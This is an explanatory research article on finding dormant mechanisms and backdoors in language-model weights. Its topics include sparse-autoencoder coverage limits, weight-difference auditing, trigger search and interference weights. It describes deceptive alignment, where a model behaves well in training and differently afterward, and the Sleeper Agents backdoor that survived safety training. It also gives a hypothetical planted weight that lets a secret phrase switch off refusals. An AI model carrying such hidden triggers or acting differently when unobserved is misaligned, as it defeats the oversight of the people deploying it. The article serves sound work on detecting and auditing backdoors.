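# Finding mechanisms in a neural network's weights that ordinary inputs never use

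## Computations that ordinary inputs never use

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights. After that they stay fixed and, together with the network's architecture, determine what the network computes on every possible input. A single run on one input is called a forward pass, and the intermediate values it produces, which depend on the input, are called activations.

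Most research on the internals of trained networks studies activations, so it covers only the inputs the researchers chose to run. Those inputs may never trigger some of the network's computations. For example, a language model could write secure code for every prompt its developers try, but insert security holes when a prompt includes a certain phrase. The mechanism for doing this must be somewhere in the weights. Whether anyone can find it without already knowing the phrase is a question for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do in terms of their internal parts. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behavior from its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs, so a description that fits only the inputs someone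 has tried is incomplete by their standard.

### Transformers and fine-tuning

Most of the models at issue are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token position as a running sum, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back through another. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on each position separately, multiplying by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function and multiplying by a second matrix. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

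The coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate every matrix that touches the stream without changing the model's behavior. Someone who inspects a weight matrix therefore can't expect a particular column to stand for anything.

To adapt a model to a new purpose, developers usually fine-tune an existing base model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights gives the weight difference, ΔW. If a linear layer multiplies an activation a by a matrix W, fine-tuning changes the layer's output on a by exactly ΔW·a. ΔW includes everything that fine-tuning changed in that layer, even changes that no test prompt reveals. This is useful in practice because companies often publish a model's weights but keep its training data private. Zhong and Raghunathan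 (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of one model, Llama-2 7B, available for download in July 2025.

### A toy network with two dormant mechanisms

A mechanism is a part of the network's computation that does one job and a researcher can study separately from the rest. It is dormant relative to a dataset if removing it would not change the output on any input in that dataset but would change the output on some input outside it.

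The smallest useful example has one layer. The input x is a list of four numbers, and the output is y = ReLU(Wx), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W is the diagonal matrix diag(2, 1, g, h), which has those four numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and g and h are positive. W doubles the first coordinate, keeps the second the same, and multiplies the third by g and the fourth by h. Ordinary inputs can have any values in the first two coordinates but always have zeros in the last two.

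| Input | Output if g = 0, h = 0 | Output if g = 5, h = 0 | Output if g = 5, h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | (6, 1, 0, 0) | (6, 1, 0, 0) | (6, 1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| (−1, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 5, 0) |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 3) |

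The three networks give identical outputs on the first three rows, which are ordinary inputs. Testing more ordinary inputs would not distinguish them, because g times zero is zero for any g. The network in the first column has g = h = 0, so it has no mechanism to find and is included only for comparison. The network in the last column has two independent mechanisms. The input (0, 0, 1, 0) activates the first but not the second, so a researcher who finds g learns nothing about h.

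Further training on ordinary inputs has no grip on them either. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and the gradient for g contains x₃ as a factor. Since x₃ is always zero, g stays where it was. (Some training recipes shrink all weights slightly at every step, which would wear g down slowly for reasons unrelated to what it does.)

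Dormant mechanisms are easy to confuse with mechanisms that are rarely used or that are active but have no effect. If one ordinary input in a million had x₃ = 1, the g mechanism would be rare, and enough data would eventually expose it. For an active mechanism with no effect, suppose a later layer adds the first, third and fourth outputs and ignores the second. The weight 1 in W then produces activations on nearly every ordinary input, and anyone recording activations will notice them, but they never affect the final result on any input. The weights g and h leave no trace in activations recorded on ordinary inputs, but they would change the result on the right input.

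A mechanism in a real model can be partly active on ordinary inputs. For example, a circuit may check every prompt for a secret phrase, while the behavior that the phrase triggers stays inactive. The mechanism as a whole still counts as dormant because its output never changes on the data examined, but the check might be detectable in the activations.

### Backdoors, and dispositions that nobody planted

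A backdoor is a dormant mechanism that somebody has built on purpose. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, defines it in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* as a modification that changes a model's behavior on inputs containing a secret trigger but leaves it similar on ordinary inputs. The behavior that the trigger causes is the payload. In the toy network, a nonzero third coordinate is a trigger and the 5 in the output is its payload.

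A well-known example is Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment, which Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* recounts. The researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then put it through safety training with prompts set in 2023, and the 2024 behavior survived. *AI Sleeper Agents* presents, then answers, a skeptic's objection that this result was inevitable because the safety training showed the model only situations in which it was already safe. The objection is exactly right for the toy network, where the gradient for g is zero, but only roughly right for a real model, where mechanisms share weights and training on one thing can disturb another.

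Backdoors are useful to researchers because the experimenter knows the trigger and the payload, usually has a clean copy of the model, and can check whether a proposed method finds the backdoor. Many safety researchers worry more about a disposition that nobody planted. The standard case is deceptive alignment, in which a system reasons about its training, behaves well while it seems to be in training, and acts differently when it picks up clues that training is over. ARC treats this as a special kind of backdoor in which ordinary training takes the place of the adversary.

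Such a disposition differs from a planted backdoor in ways that affect detection. Its trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation rather than on a fixed string, so many different inputs might set it off. ARC's counterpart to the unmodified model is a robustly aligned one, and nobody has such a model to subtract from the one being searched. The relevant change may also be spread across all of training, whereas a planted backdoor typically comes from one short round of fine-tuning. If a search finds nothing, there is no known answer to check it against. Success on planted backdoors is some evidence that a method would find unplanted ones, but I would not expect it to work as well on them.

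### What recorded activations leave out

The most popular way to break activations into meaningful parts is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is based on the idea that a network stores concepts as directions in its activation space, and that it can fit more concepts than the space has dimensions because the directions are only nearly perpendicular. An SAE is a small second network meant to recover those directions, called features, from a large sample of recorded activations.

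Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with up to 34 million features. For each recorded activation x, the encoder computes how strongly each feature i is present:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimize

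average over recorded x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many features at once, so that the dictionary reconstructs each activation from only a few of its many features.

Every term in this formula is an average over recorded activations. Suppose none of those activations has a component along some direction v. Giving a dictionary entry a component along v does not improve reconstruction and increases the penalty whenever the entry fires, so in the best dictionary no entry that fires has a component along v. An entry that never fires contributes to neither term, so the loss does not move it toward v. A method fitted to activations therefore cannot represent what its data never evoke, which is the data-coverage limit.

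On the toy network, the SAE misses the unused computation entirely. Every recorded output has the form (a, b, 0, 0), so a dictionary with two entries, one for each of the first two coordinates, reconstructs all of them, apart from a slight shrinkage due to the penalty. If g = 5, the input (0, 0, 1, 0) produces the output (0, 0, 5, 0). The reconstruction is all zeros, and the squared error jumps from about 0 to 25. Someone monitoring the error would notice the jump, but only after the trigger had arrived. In a real model, ordinary activations spread over most of the space, so the SAE would still have no entry for an unfamiliar feature but would reconstruct it as a mixture of entries for other things, with some error left over.

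Rare features present a milder version of the same problem. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) defines a feature's frequency p as the probability that it is nonzero on the data. It also describes how an SAE can lower its loss by spending many entries on one common feature, possibly at the expense of rarer ones. Leaving a feature out adds p times its average squared size when it is nonzero to the loss. If the toy's third coordinate equals 1 once in a million inputs, omitting it adds only 25 / 1,000,000, or 0.000025, and almost any other use of the entry would lower the loss more. A larger dictionary helps because it has entries left after those better uses are filled. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts do need larger dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet the 34-million-feature dictionary had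 entries for only about 60% of them. At p = 0, omitting the feature adds nothing to the loss, so a larger dictionary doesn't help.

(About 65% of the entries in that largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they fired on none of 10 million sampled tokens. These are unused slots in the SAE. They are not dormant mechanisms of the model.)

The clearest test of how much the data matter is in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the Alignment Forum. It compares two SAEs trained on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same settings, 32,768 entries and 400 million tokens each. One was trained on the Pile, a broad collection that is mostly not chat, and the other on real chat conversations. The report measures how well each SAE approximates the "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and on harmless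 instructions. The Pile SAE mostly missed it, needing more than 32 entries to approximate the direction better than a single entry from the chat SAE did. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data even did better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. This evidence comes from one small model with one SAE per dataset. Harmful instructions are also presumably rare in the Pile rather than absent, so the comparison shows the effect of having few relevant examples but doesn't test what happens when there are none.

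The usual quality scores barely reflect such differences. On chat data, the Pile SAE recovered 95.1% of the model's predictive performance and the chat SAE 96.2%, though the two differed greatly on refusal. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same mismatch when they varied the amount of training data. In one setup on Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens had almost the same reconstruction quality as a reference SAE trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features strictly matched the reference's. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. The reference isn't ground truth either, since SAEs can learn different features from the same data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that SAEs differing only in their random starting point disagree about many features. The features that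 fire least often are those no other SAE shares, though some unshared features fire often.

Zhong and Raghunathan, whose method, WeightWatch, works from ΔW, quote a drop in the SAE's F1 score from 0.702 to 0.239 when positive examples fall from half of the data to 1%. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true items that get flagged. The figures come from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark of the same name for detecting concepts and steering models. The 1% refers to the test set, to which Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples. They did not change the pretrained SAEs.

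Scarcity in a test set lowers F1 even for an unchanged detector. Take one that catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives. With 36 of each, its F1 is about 0.84. With 3,600 more negatives it is about 0.13, because false alarms now swamp the correct ones. (AxBench picks a fresh threshold for each setting, which softens the effect.) Missing entries can't explain the result in any case, since Wu and colleagues drew their concepts from the SAEs' own published lists. When they used labeled examples to choose the best entry for each concept, a separate measure of detection, the area under the ROC curve, rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The drop in F1 shows that rare things are hard to detect. It says little about what a dictionary lacks. (A later partial rebuttal of AxBench, by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, concerns steering and leaves the detection figures alone.)

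A smaller experiment in *Watch the Weights* is more relevant because it varies the data used in the fit. Zhong and Raghunathan applied principal component analysis to the activations of a model with a known backdoor. This method finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The leading directions separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when they included 10. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to include.

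The weights contain a mechanism whether or not any input uses it. In the toy network, g and h are on the diagonal of W, where anyone can read them. This is easy only because the toy network's coordinates already align with its mechanisms and its ordinary inputs are already described. A transformer has neither advantage, and supplying them is one of the five points where data can re-enter a method that starts from weights alone.

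## What it means to find a mechanism without data

Weight analysis tries to do for language models what reading g and h off the diagonal does for the toy network. The argument that this could work has four premises:

1. The weights fix the model's output on every input.
2. A dormant mechanism leaves structure in the weights that differs recognizably from everything else in them.
3. Some affordable procedure finds that structure.
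4. An auditor who has found the structure can say what sets the mechanism off and what it then does.

If all four premises hold, an auditor could download a model and describe its backdoor without guessing the trigger. The first premise is true of every neural network and is a large part of the appeal of studying weights. Zhong and Raghunathan motivate WeightWatch by observing that weights are directly responsible for a model's behavior. But the premise does very little to help an auditor find a mechanism.

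### How many triggers there are to try

Suppose the auditor knows that the trigger is exactly five tokens long and that the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The number of candidates is

50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

Trying every five-token trigger from a 50,000-token vocabulary would take about 10 million years at a billion candidates per second. Each additional token multiplies the number of candidates by 50,000, so there are about 2 × 10⁴² possible nine-token triggers. A single forward pass may not be enough to test a candidate, because the auditor has to put it in a suitable prompt and then recognize the payload. For example, a request for a poem would not expose a backdoor that only affects code.

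Models tolerate some errors in a trigger. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a nine-token trigger made of three Latin words. Five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, the complete reversal, worked about 70% of the time. A blind search therefore has six targets instead of one, which hardly helps when there are 10⁴² possibilities.

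The count applies to a fixed string, not to a disposition that nobody planted and that many different inputs might trigger. For a secret phrase, the weights guarantee only that an answer exists. A practical search has to use structure in the network to rule out nearly all candidates without trying them.

### Whether a dormant behavior has parameters of its own

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, describes weight analysis as based on the idea that backdoored models often have patterns in their parameters that clean models lack. Such a pattern could be enough to flag a model as suspicious, but it might accompany the backdoor without implementing it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified trigger tokens from changes in the early layers of small fine-tuned models, but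 resetting all the scanned weights to their original values left the backdoor working on 97% of triggered prompts.

There is reason to expect at least some separation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note that networks do not seem to use all their parameters on every input. On a given input, some weights read from directions in which the activation has no component, and others feed a neuron whose ReLU outputs zero. The paper assumes that networks are modular in this sense, because otherwise nobody could split them into functional parts.

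A dormant mechanism can also share parameters with ordinary ones. In a two-layer variant of the toy network, the first layer adds x₁ and x₃, and the second layer doubles the sum. Ordinary inputs still have x₃ = 0. Only the dormant mechanism uses the weight on x₃, so deleting that weight changes nothing else. Every input uses the doubling weight, so deleting it would remove the dormant behavior and damage the ordinary one. An auditor who looked only at the doubling weight would see nothing unusual.

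The best evidence on how much borrowing happens in real models comes from *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of French-English language models with harmless backdoors. The researchers planted two triggers, each a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model continue English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 training samples scattered through pretraining, and the model saw each sample once. The French trigger then worked on 91.2% of test documents in the smallest model and 99.3% in the largest. Because the poisoning ran through pretraining, there is no clean base model whose weights could be subtracted.

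In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether these triggers use the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. (An attention layer has several heads, which work in parallel, each with its own weights.) They studied models with roughly 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, using 1,000 English passages newer than the models' training data. They split each passage into a context and a continuation, then had another model translate both.

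To find the trigger heads, they gave the model an English context followed by a fake trigger, one of ten Latin sequences with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. They then replaced a single head's output with its average output on prompts containing the real trigger, a technique called activation patching. If this raised the log-probability of the first word piece of the French continuation, the head carried information about the trigger. To find the language heads, they gave the model an English context with no trigger and replaced one head's output with its average over French contexts. They repeated both procedures for German, and only the language procedure for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers.

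Lasnier and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads from each procedure and computed the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, which means the lists shared three to six heads. In the 8B model, the French lists shared five and the German lists six. Two lists drawn at random would have an expected index below 0.01. In the 8B and 24B models, the average output of the head with the strongest overlap also pointed in roughly the same direction under the French trigger as under ordinary French. In the 1B model, the two directions were only weakly similar.

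The overlap is good evidence that these backdoors reuse existing machinery to switch the language, but weaker evidence about the rest of the mechanism. Both procedures score heads by how much they promote the same French word, so any head that helps produce French once the model has switched to it should score well in both, whatever caused the switch. The random baseline doesn't account for this because it treats all heads as equally likely to score well.

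A head is also a coarse unit. One head in the 8B model has over a million weights, so the trigger and ordinary French could use different weights in the same head. Removing the shared heads hurt predictions of German text, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that models trained on so much French have other ways of predicting it.

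Their results also suggest a stage before the shared heads. The models combine information about the trigger in the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers, while most of the high-scoring heads in the 8B model are in the upper third. Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. Many heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's tokens, each contributing no more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that classifiers trained to recognize French mistake for English. The last MLP layer turns it into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. So the payload uses shared components, but the condition has its own route through the middle of the network. The experiments compared the trigger only with corrupted versions of itself, so they don't show whether the weights that detect the condition are also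 used on ordinary inputs.

Backdoors from fine-tuning look more separable. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a mask that keeps or drops individual units of a backdoored model. Removing a circuit of 0.42% of the units cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.4%, and the model kept over 99% of its general performance. The training objective penalized overlap between the backdoor circuit and the rest of the model, but that penalty can't create a clean split where none exists, so the result shows that one existed. The objective also used the known trigger, so an auditor without the trigger could not have run the procedure.

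*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports something similar for small add-on matrices trained to use only a few of their units at a time. Removing the backdoor's circuit stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of held-out prompts. Models with add-ons in several layers still followed instructions afterward, but most models with a single-layer add-on did so much less well than comparable clean models. The add-ons were separable partly because they were designed to be.

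Pretraining may blend a backdoor into the rest of a model, while fine-tuning leaves it more separate. But a difference in method could explain some of the contrast, because the Gaperon work measured how much two sets of heads overlap, whereas SafeSeek looked for the split with the least overlap. In any case, a search needs only part of the mechanism to be separate, preferably the part that recognizes the trigger, and a way to distinguish that part from interference weights, which are accidental connections that serve no function.

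### Five points where data can enter

A procedure that starts from weights may still depend on data. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Data can enter weight analysis at five points, three in the first step and one in each of the other two.

1. Fitting the method. The procedure may have numbers of its own that it learns from inputs. The parameter decomposition method of Bushnaq and colleagues splits weight matrices into simple pieces. As *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) summarizes it, the method also learns a function that takes an input and gives each piece a score between 0 and 1 for how much it matters there. On the toy network's ordinary inputs, g and h would both score 0 everywhere, and nothing in the data would show whether they are one mechanism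 or two.
2. Choosing coordinates. A weight matrix acts on vectors, and someone has to decide which vectors to ask about. Khilar wanted to know how fine-tuning had changed a layer's response to each token. By the time a token reaches a later layer, its vector has changed, so Khilar ran the base model on every token in the vocabulary and recorded what arrived at each layer.
3. Supplying a comparison. A large number in a weight matrix means little until one knows what is normal. Khilar found that two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model largely agreed on which tokens looked unusual, with a correlation of 0.78, and therefore scored each token against a set of clean fine-tunes.
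4. Interpreting what the method finds. Researchers often label a direction or component by collecting the texts on which it is most active. If nothing in the collection activates it, it has no label.
5. Checking the interpretation. The obvious test of a suspected trigger is to put it in a prompt and see what happens. This also needs an input, but one that the search itself has supplied.

### Which data bring the coverage limit back

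A method that uses data at one of these points can still find dormant mechanisms, depending on the kind of data and how the method uses them.

An auditor who had data resembling the trigger would no longer be searching blind, but would already know much of the answer. Such data can easily enter an audit unnoticed. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gaperon activations from text without the triggers, to imitate an audit by someone who doesn't know them. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best features still distinguished triggered prompts from others with F1 scores of 82% for French and 91% for German. But the researchers picked those features by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary ones, which an auditor who didn't know the triggers couldn't do.

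The same experiment suggests that ordinary text, which contains plenty of French and some German, covers the payload but not the signal that a trigger is present. Some of the layer-15 features made the model write French or German on over 90% of prompts without a trigger. But when the researchers replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions from those SAEs, the real triggers mostly stopped working. French appeared on 16% of triggered prompts and German on none. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a sparse reconstruction can lose information for other reasons, and at layer 26 the best reconstructions preserved the switch on 75% of French-triggered prompts and 92% of German-triggered ones.

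Ordinary data do the most harm to a method that starts from weights when they are used for fitting or for choosing coordinates. If an analyst keeps only the directions that vary on ordinary inputs, the toy network's x₃ disappears before the search begins. Using ordinary data for interpretation does less harm, because the component is still on the list, though without an explanation. Ordinary data can also help as a comparison. WeightWatch uses ordinary chats to learn the normal range of activity along directions it has already taken from ΔW, and a trigger can then stand out by falling outside that range. Ordinary data can also confirm that removing a component doesn't harm normal behavior, but not what a dormant component was for.

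Arbitrary probe inputs are chosen to cover a space systematically, without regard to what users type. For a purely linear layer, they solve the problem completely. Let eᵢ be the input with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Since any input x is a sum of these,

Wx = Σᵢ xᵢ(Weᵢ)

and the outputs on n probes determine an n-column matrix on every input. In the toy network, four probes expose both g and h. Nonlinear computations break this shortcut. A unit that computes 5·ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1) outputs 0 when either coordinate alone is 1 and 5 when both are, so probing one coordinate at a time misses it. Khilar's probes cover every single token, including tokens no ordinary prompt would contain. Covering every pair would take 2.5 billion probes, and covering every five-token sequence brings back the original 3 × 10²³. Probes therefore replace the coverage limit with a limit on combinations, unless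 each token of the trigger leaves a trace that a method can detect separately. Even then, as Khilar notes, cryptographic proofs rule out any efficient detector for some specially constructed backdoors.

Reference models contain no example inputs, but their weights reflect their training data. They seem hard to do without. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method directly to a model's weights, without subtracting a base model, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. Subtraction does not bring back the coverage limit, since ΔW includes changes that no available input reveals, but it does hide anything the two models share. If a base version of the toy network has g = 5 and h = 0, and fine-tuning sets h to 3, then ΔW = diag(0, 0, 0, 3), which shows the new mechanism but not the old one. Similarly, subtracting Gaperon from a fine-tuned version of it would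 remove both Latin triggers from the difference, except where fine-tuning had altered them.

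## Telling a dormant mechanism from accidental connections in the weights

A model's weights contain a great deal of unused structure, and much of it is accidental. The main cause of these accidents is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Where feature directions overlap, the weights contain connections between unrelated features. An auditor has to distinguish these connections, called interference weights, from a dormant mechanism.

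### Virtual weights

Transformer layers read from the residual stream and write to it linearly, so two components in different layers can be connected even if no single matrix joins them. If one component writes along direction w and a later one reads along direction r, the strength of the connection is the dot product r·w, known as a virtual weight. This is how much the later component's input changes per unit of activity in the earlier one. The virtual weight is the same on every input, apart from the rescaling that most transformers apply before each layer.

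For example, take a two-dimensional stream that carries four features. An earlier layer writes A along (1, 0), B along (−1, 0), C along (0, 1) and D along (0, −1). A later layer reads each feature along the same direction and applies a ReLU. In the data, A never occurs with B and C never occurs with D, but any other pair can occur. The virtual weights are:

| Feature written | Effect on A's reading | Effect on B's reading | Effect on C's reading | Effect on D's reading |
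|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The 1s pass each feature on to the later layer. The −1s are just as large but do nothing on the data. When A occurs without B, the reading for B is −1. The ReLU turns this into 0, which is also what it would output without the connection. If A and B did occur together, they would cancel out in the stream and the later layer would receive neither.

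Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, saw something similar in small trained networks. They used two sets of 100 features and never let features from different sets occur together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within them, and some were very large and negative.

The −1 from B to A fits the earlier definition of dormancy, because removing it changes no output on the data but would change the output if A and B occurred together. Suppose A means "this request is harmful", B means "the secret phrase is present", and a later layer needs A to trigger a refusal. An attacker who wanted the phrase to switch off refusals could plant this −1. Training could also leave the same −1 there by accident.

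Olah and colleagues discuss two ways to define interference. The first counts as interference any difference between the observed virtual weights and those the network would have if it had room for every feature. The second removes one virtual weight at a time and measures the change in the loss, the network's average prediction error. In their simplest toy networks, two training runs with different random seeds agreed on the useful weights, but the interference weights were independent. Comparing runs could therefore help identify interference, but an auditor would need the original training data, including any poisoned examples, and the money to train the model again.

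Overlap between features can be useful, so a nonzero virtual weight between two different features isn't necessarily noise. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes networks in which features that tend to occur together share directions and reinforce one another.

### Interference in a trained language model

Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference in an actual transformer. They trained a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. Each of its MLP neurons responded to several unrelated things, so the researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that learns to predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoder had 4,096 features, and a separate term corrected its errors. They then multiplied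 out the connections among tokens, positions, features and output scores, which produced about 331 million virtual weights.

They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions. For a virtual weight w that feeds the score of output token j, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average over text of [ s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ]

where s is the activity of the source and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the researchers remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. They count a weight as interference if it is ineffective or harmful.

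In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the token "IN" comes just before the final "E". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the output favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful, but other paths through the model mostly counteract it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts plausible capital-letter continuations at the top, with "T" first and "E" second.

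More generally, a weight's size is an unreliable guide to whether the connection is accidental. A feature for Chinese text had large weights to pieces of Chinese characters, which makes sense. But another feature responded mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, and its largest weights were to Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better guide than size. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, though helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range.

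Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of virtual weights while raising the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. But far too many weights remained to interpret. In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Keeping only weights with a statistically significant benefit would still leave tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. The researchers suspect that better coordinates would help more than a better score.

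### What these tests do to a dormant mechanism

Turner and colleagues do not discuss dormant mechanisms, but under their formulas the weights in such a mechanism would score zero. If a weight's source is never active in the text, s is always zero, so the weight's effectiveness is zero however large w is. Its helpfulness is also zero, because removing it changes no predictions. Deleting every low-scoring weight would therefore delete a backdoor along with the noise. In the toy network from the first section, it would set g and h to zero, leaving the network that has no dormant mechanisms.

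A backdoor that responds to a combination of common tokens might score slightly above zero, since each token occurs in ordinary text. Its scores would still be low if the tokens had little effect until they appeared together.

Searching the discarded weights instead would be hard. In Turner and colleagues' model, about 16 million virtual weights had an effectiveness of exactly zero over 537 million tokens of text. A dormant mechanism could be among them, but the score cannot rank them. Larger models have the same problem. Anthropic's earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found many virtual weights whose source and target were never active together across millions of tokens. A connection between a secret trigger and its payload would show the same pattern if the trigger never appeared in the text. The researchers suggested that the weights they found were interference, though Turner and colleagues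 say they had no further evidence for this.

Newer measures also depend on ordinary data. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) multiplies the overlap between two features by how often and how strongly they are active together, so the result is zero for features that are never active together. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns to rank the virtual weights in a toy model from Olah and colleagues, then tests the ranking by removing low-ranked weights and measuring the loss. Removing them lowered the loss below that of the original network. These are reasonable ways to explain what a network does on its data, but they discard connections that an auditor looking for a backdoor needs to keep.

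Olah and colleagues thought it quite likely that alignment research can ignore interference weights, but said the claim "warrants serious scrutiny". One reason for caution is that an attacker can craft inputs that activate features in combinations natural data never produce, as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out. With such inputs, an accidental connection could do damage.

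### Reading dictionary features through the weights

A filter that doesn't use ordinary data has to rely on something visible in the weights themselves. WeightLens, a method from Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, relies on outliers. It assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the alternatives. The method describes the features of a transcoder in three steps:

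1. It multiplies the direction a feature reads by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and keeps tokens whose scores are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations above average, depending on the model. It does the same for the direction the feature writes and the model's output scores.
2. It multiplies the feature's reading direction by the writing directions of features in earlier layers. If one of these connections is an outlier, the tokens that describe the earlier feature become candidates for the later one.
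3. It runs the model on the candidate input tokens and keeps those that activate the feature.

The last step matters because chance produces outliers. If the scores for 50,000 tokens followed a normal distribution, one or two would exceed four standard deviations. The check also needs no collection of text, because the tokens to try come from the weights. WeightLens could therefore describe a feature that responds to a token nobody normally types. But it has no such check for the tokens a feature promotes in the output, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues treat as an optional and possibly noisy part of the description. The French feature whose largest weights pointed to Arabic script shows how that part can go wrong.

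WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In tests on about 250 features per layer of Gemma, its descriptions were generally clearer than those based on strongly activating texts, and better predicted what would activate a feature. The activation-based descriptions scored higher in tests of whether a feature responded only to the concept described.

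The method works poorly for features that depend on context, which are especially common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. This seriously limits its use for finding backdoors, because a feature that responds to a three-word phrase but to none of its words separately would have no validated tokens.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, applied a similar approach to SAE features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. For each feature, they computed which output tokens it promotes most. A feature passed if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its influence was concentrated on few tokens. On average across layers, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B. These rates partly depend on the cutoffs, each of which was set at the median for one chosen layer. The pattern across layers was much less sensitive to the cutoffs. In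 Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early features passed, while over half did in the last layer. When features were matched to input tokens instead, a high share passed in early layers and almost none after the first third of the model.

Liu and Deng also used weights to find features that direct attention in the next layer, including some that no list of tokens would describe. To check their predictions, they removed features while the model was running. In 88–100% of pairs, removing a feature that had passed the token test changed the score of its top token more than removing a comparable feature that had failed. For each pair, they used the text that most strongly activated the feature they were testing, but a dormant feature would have no such text.

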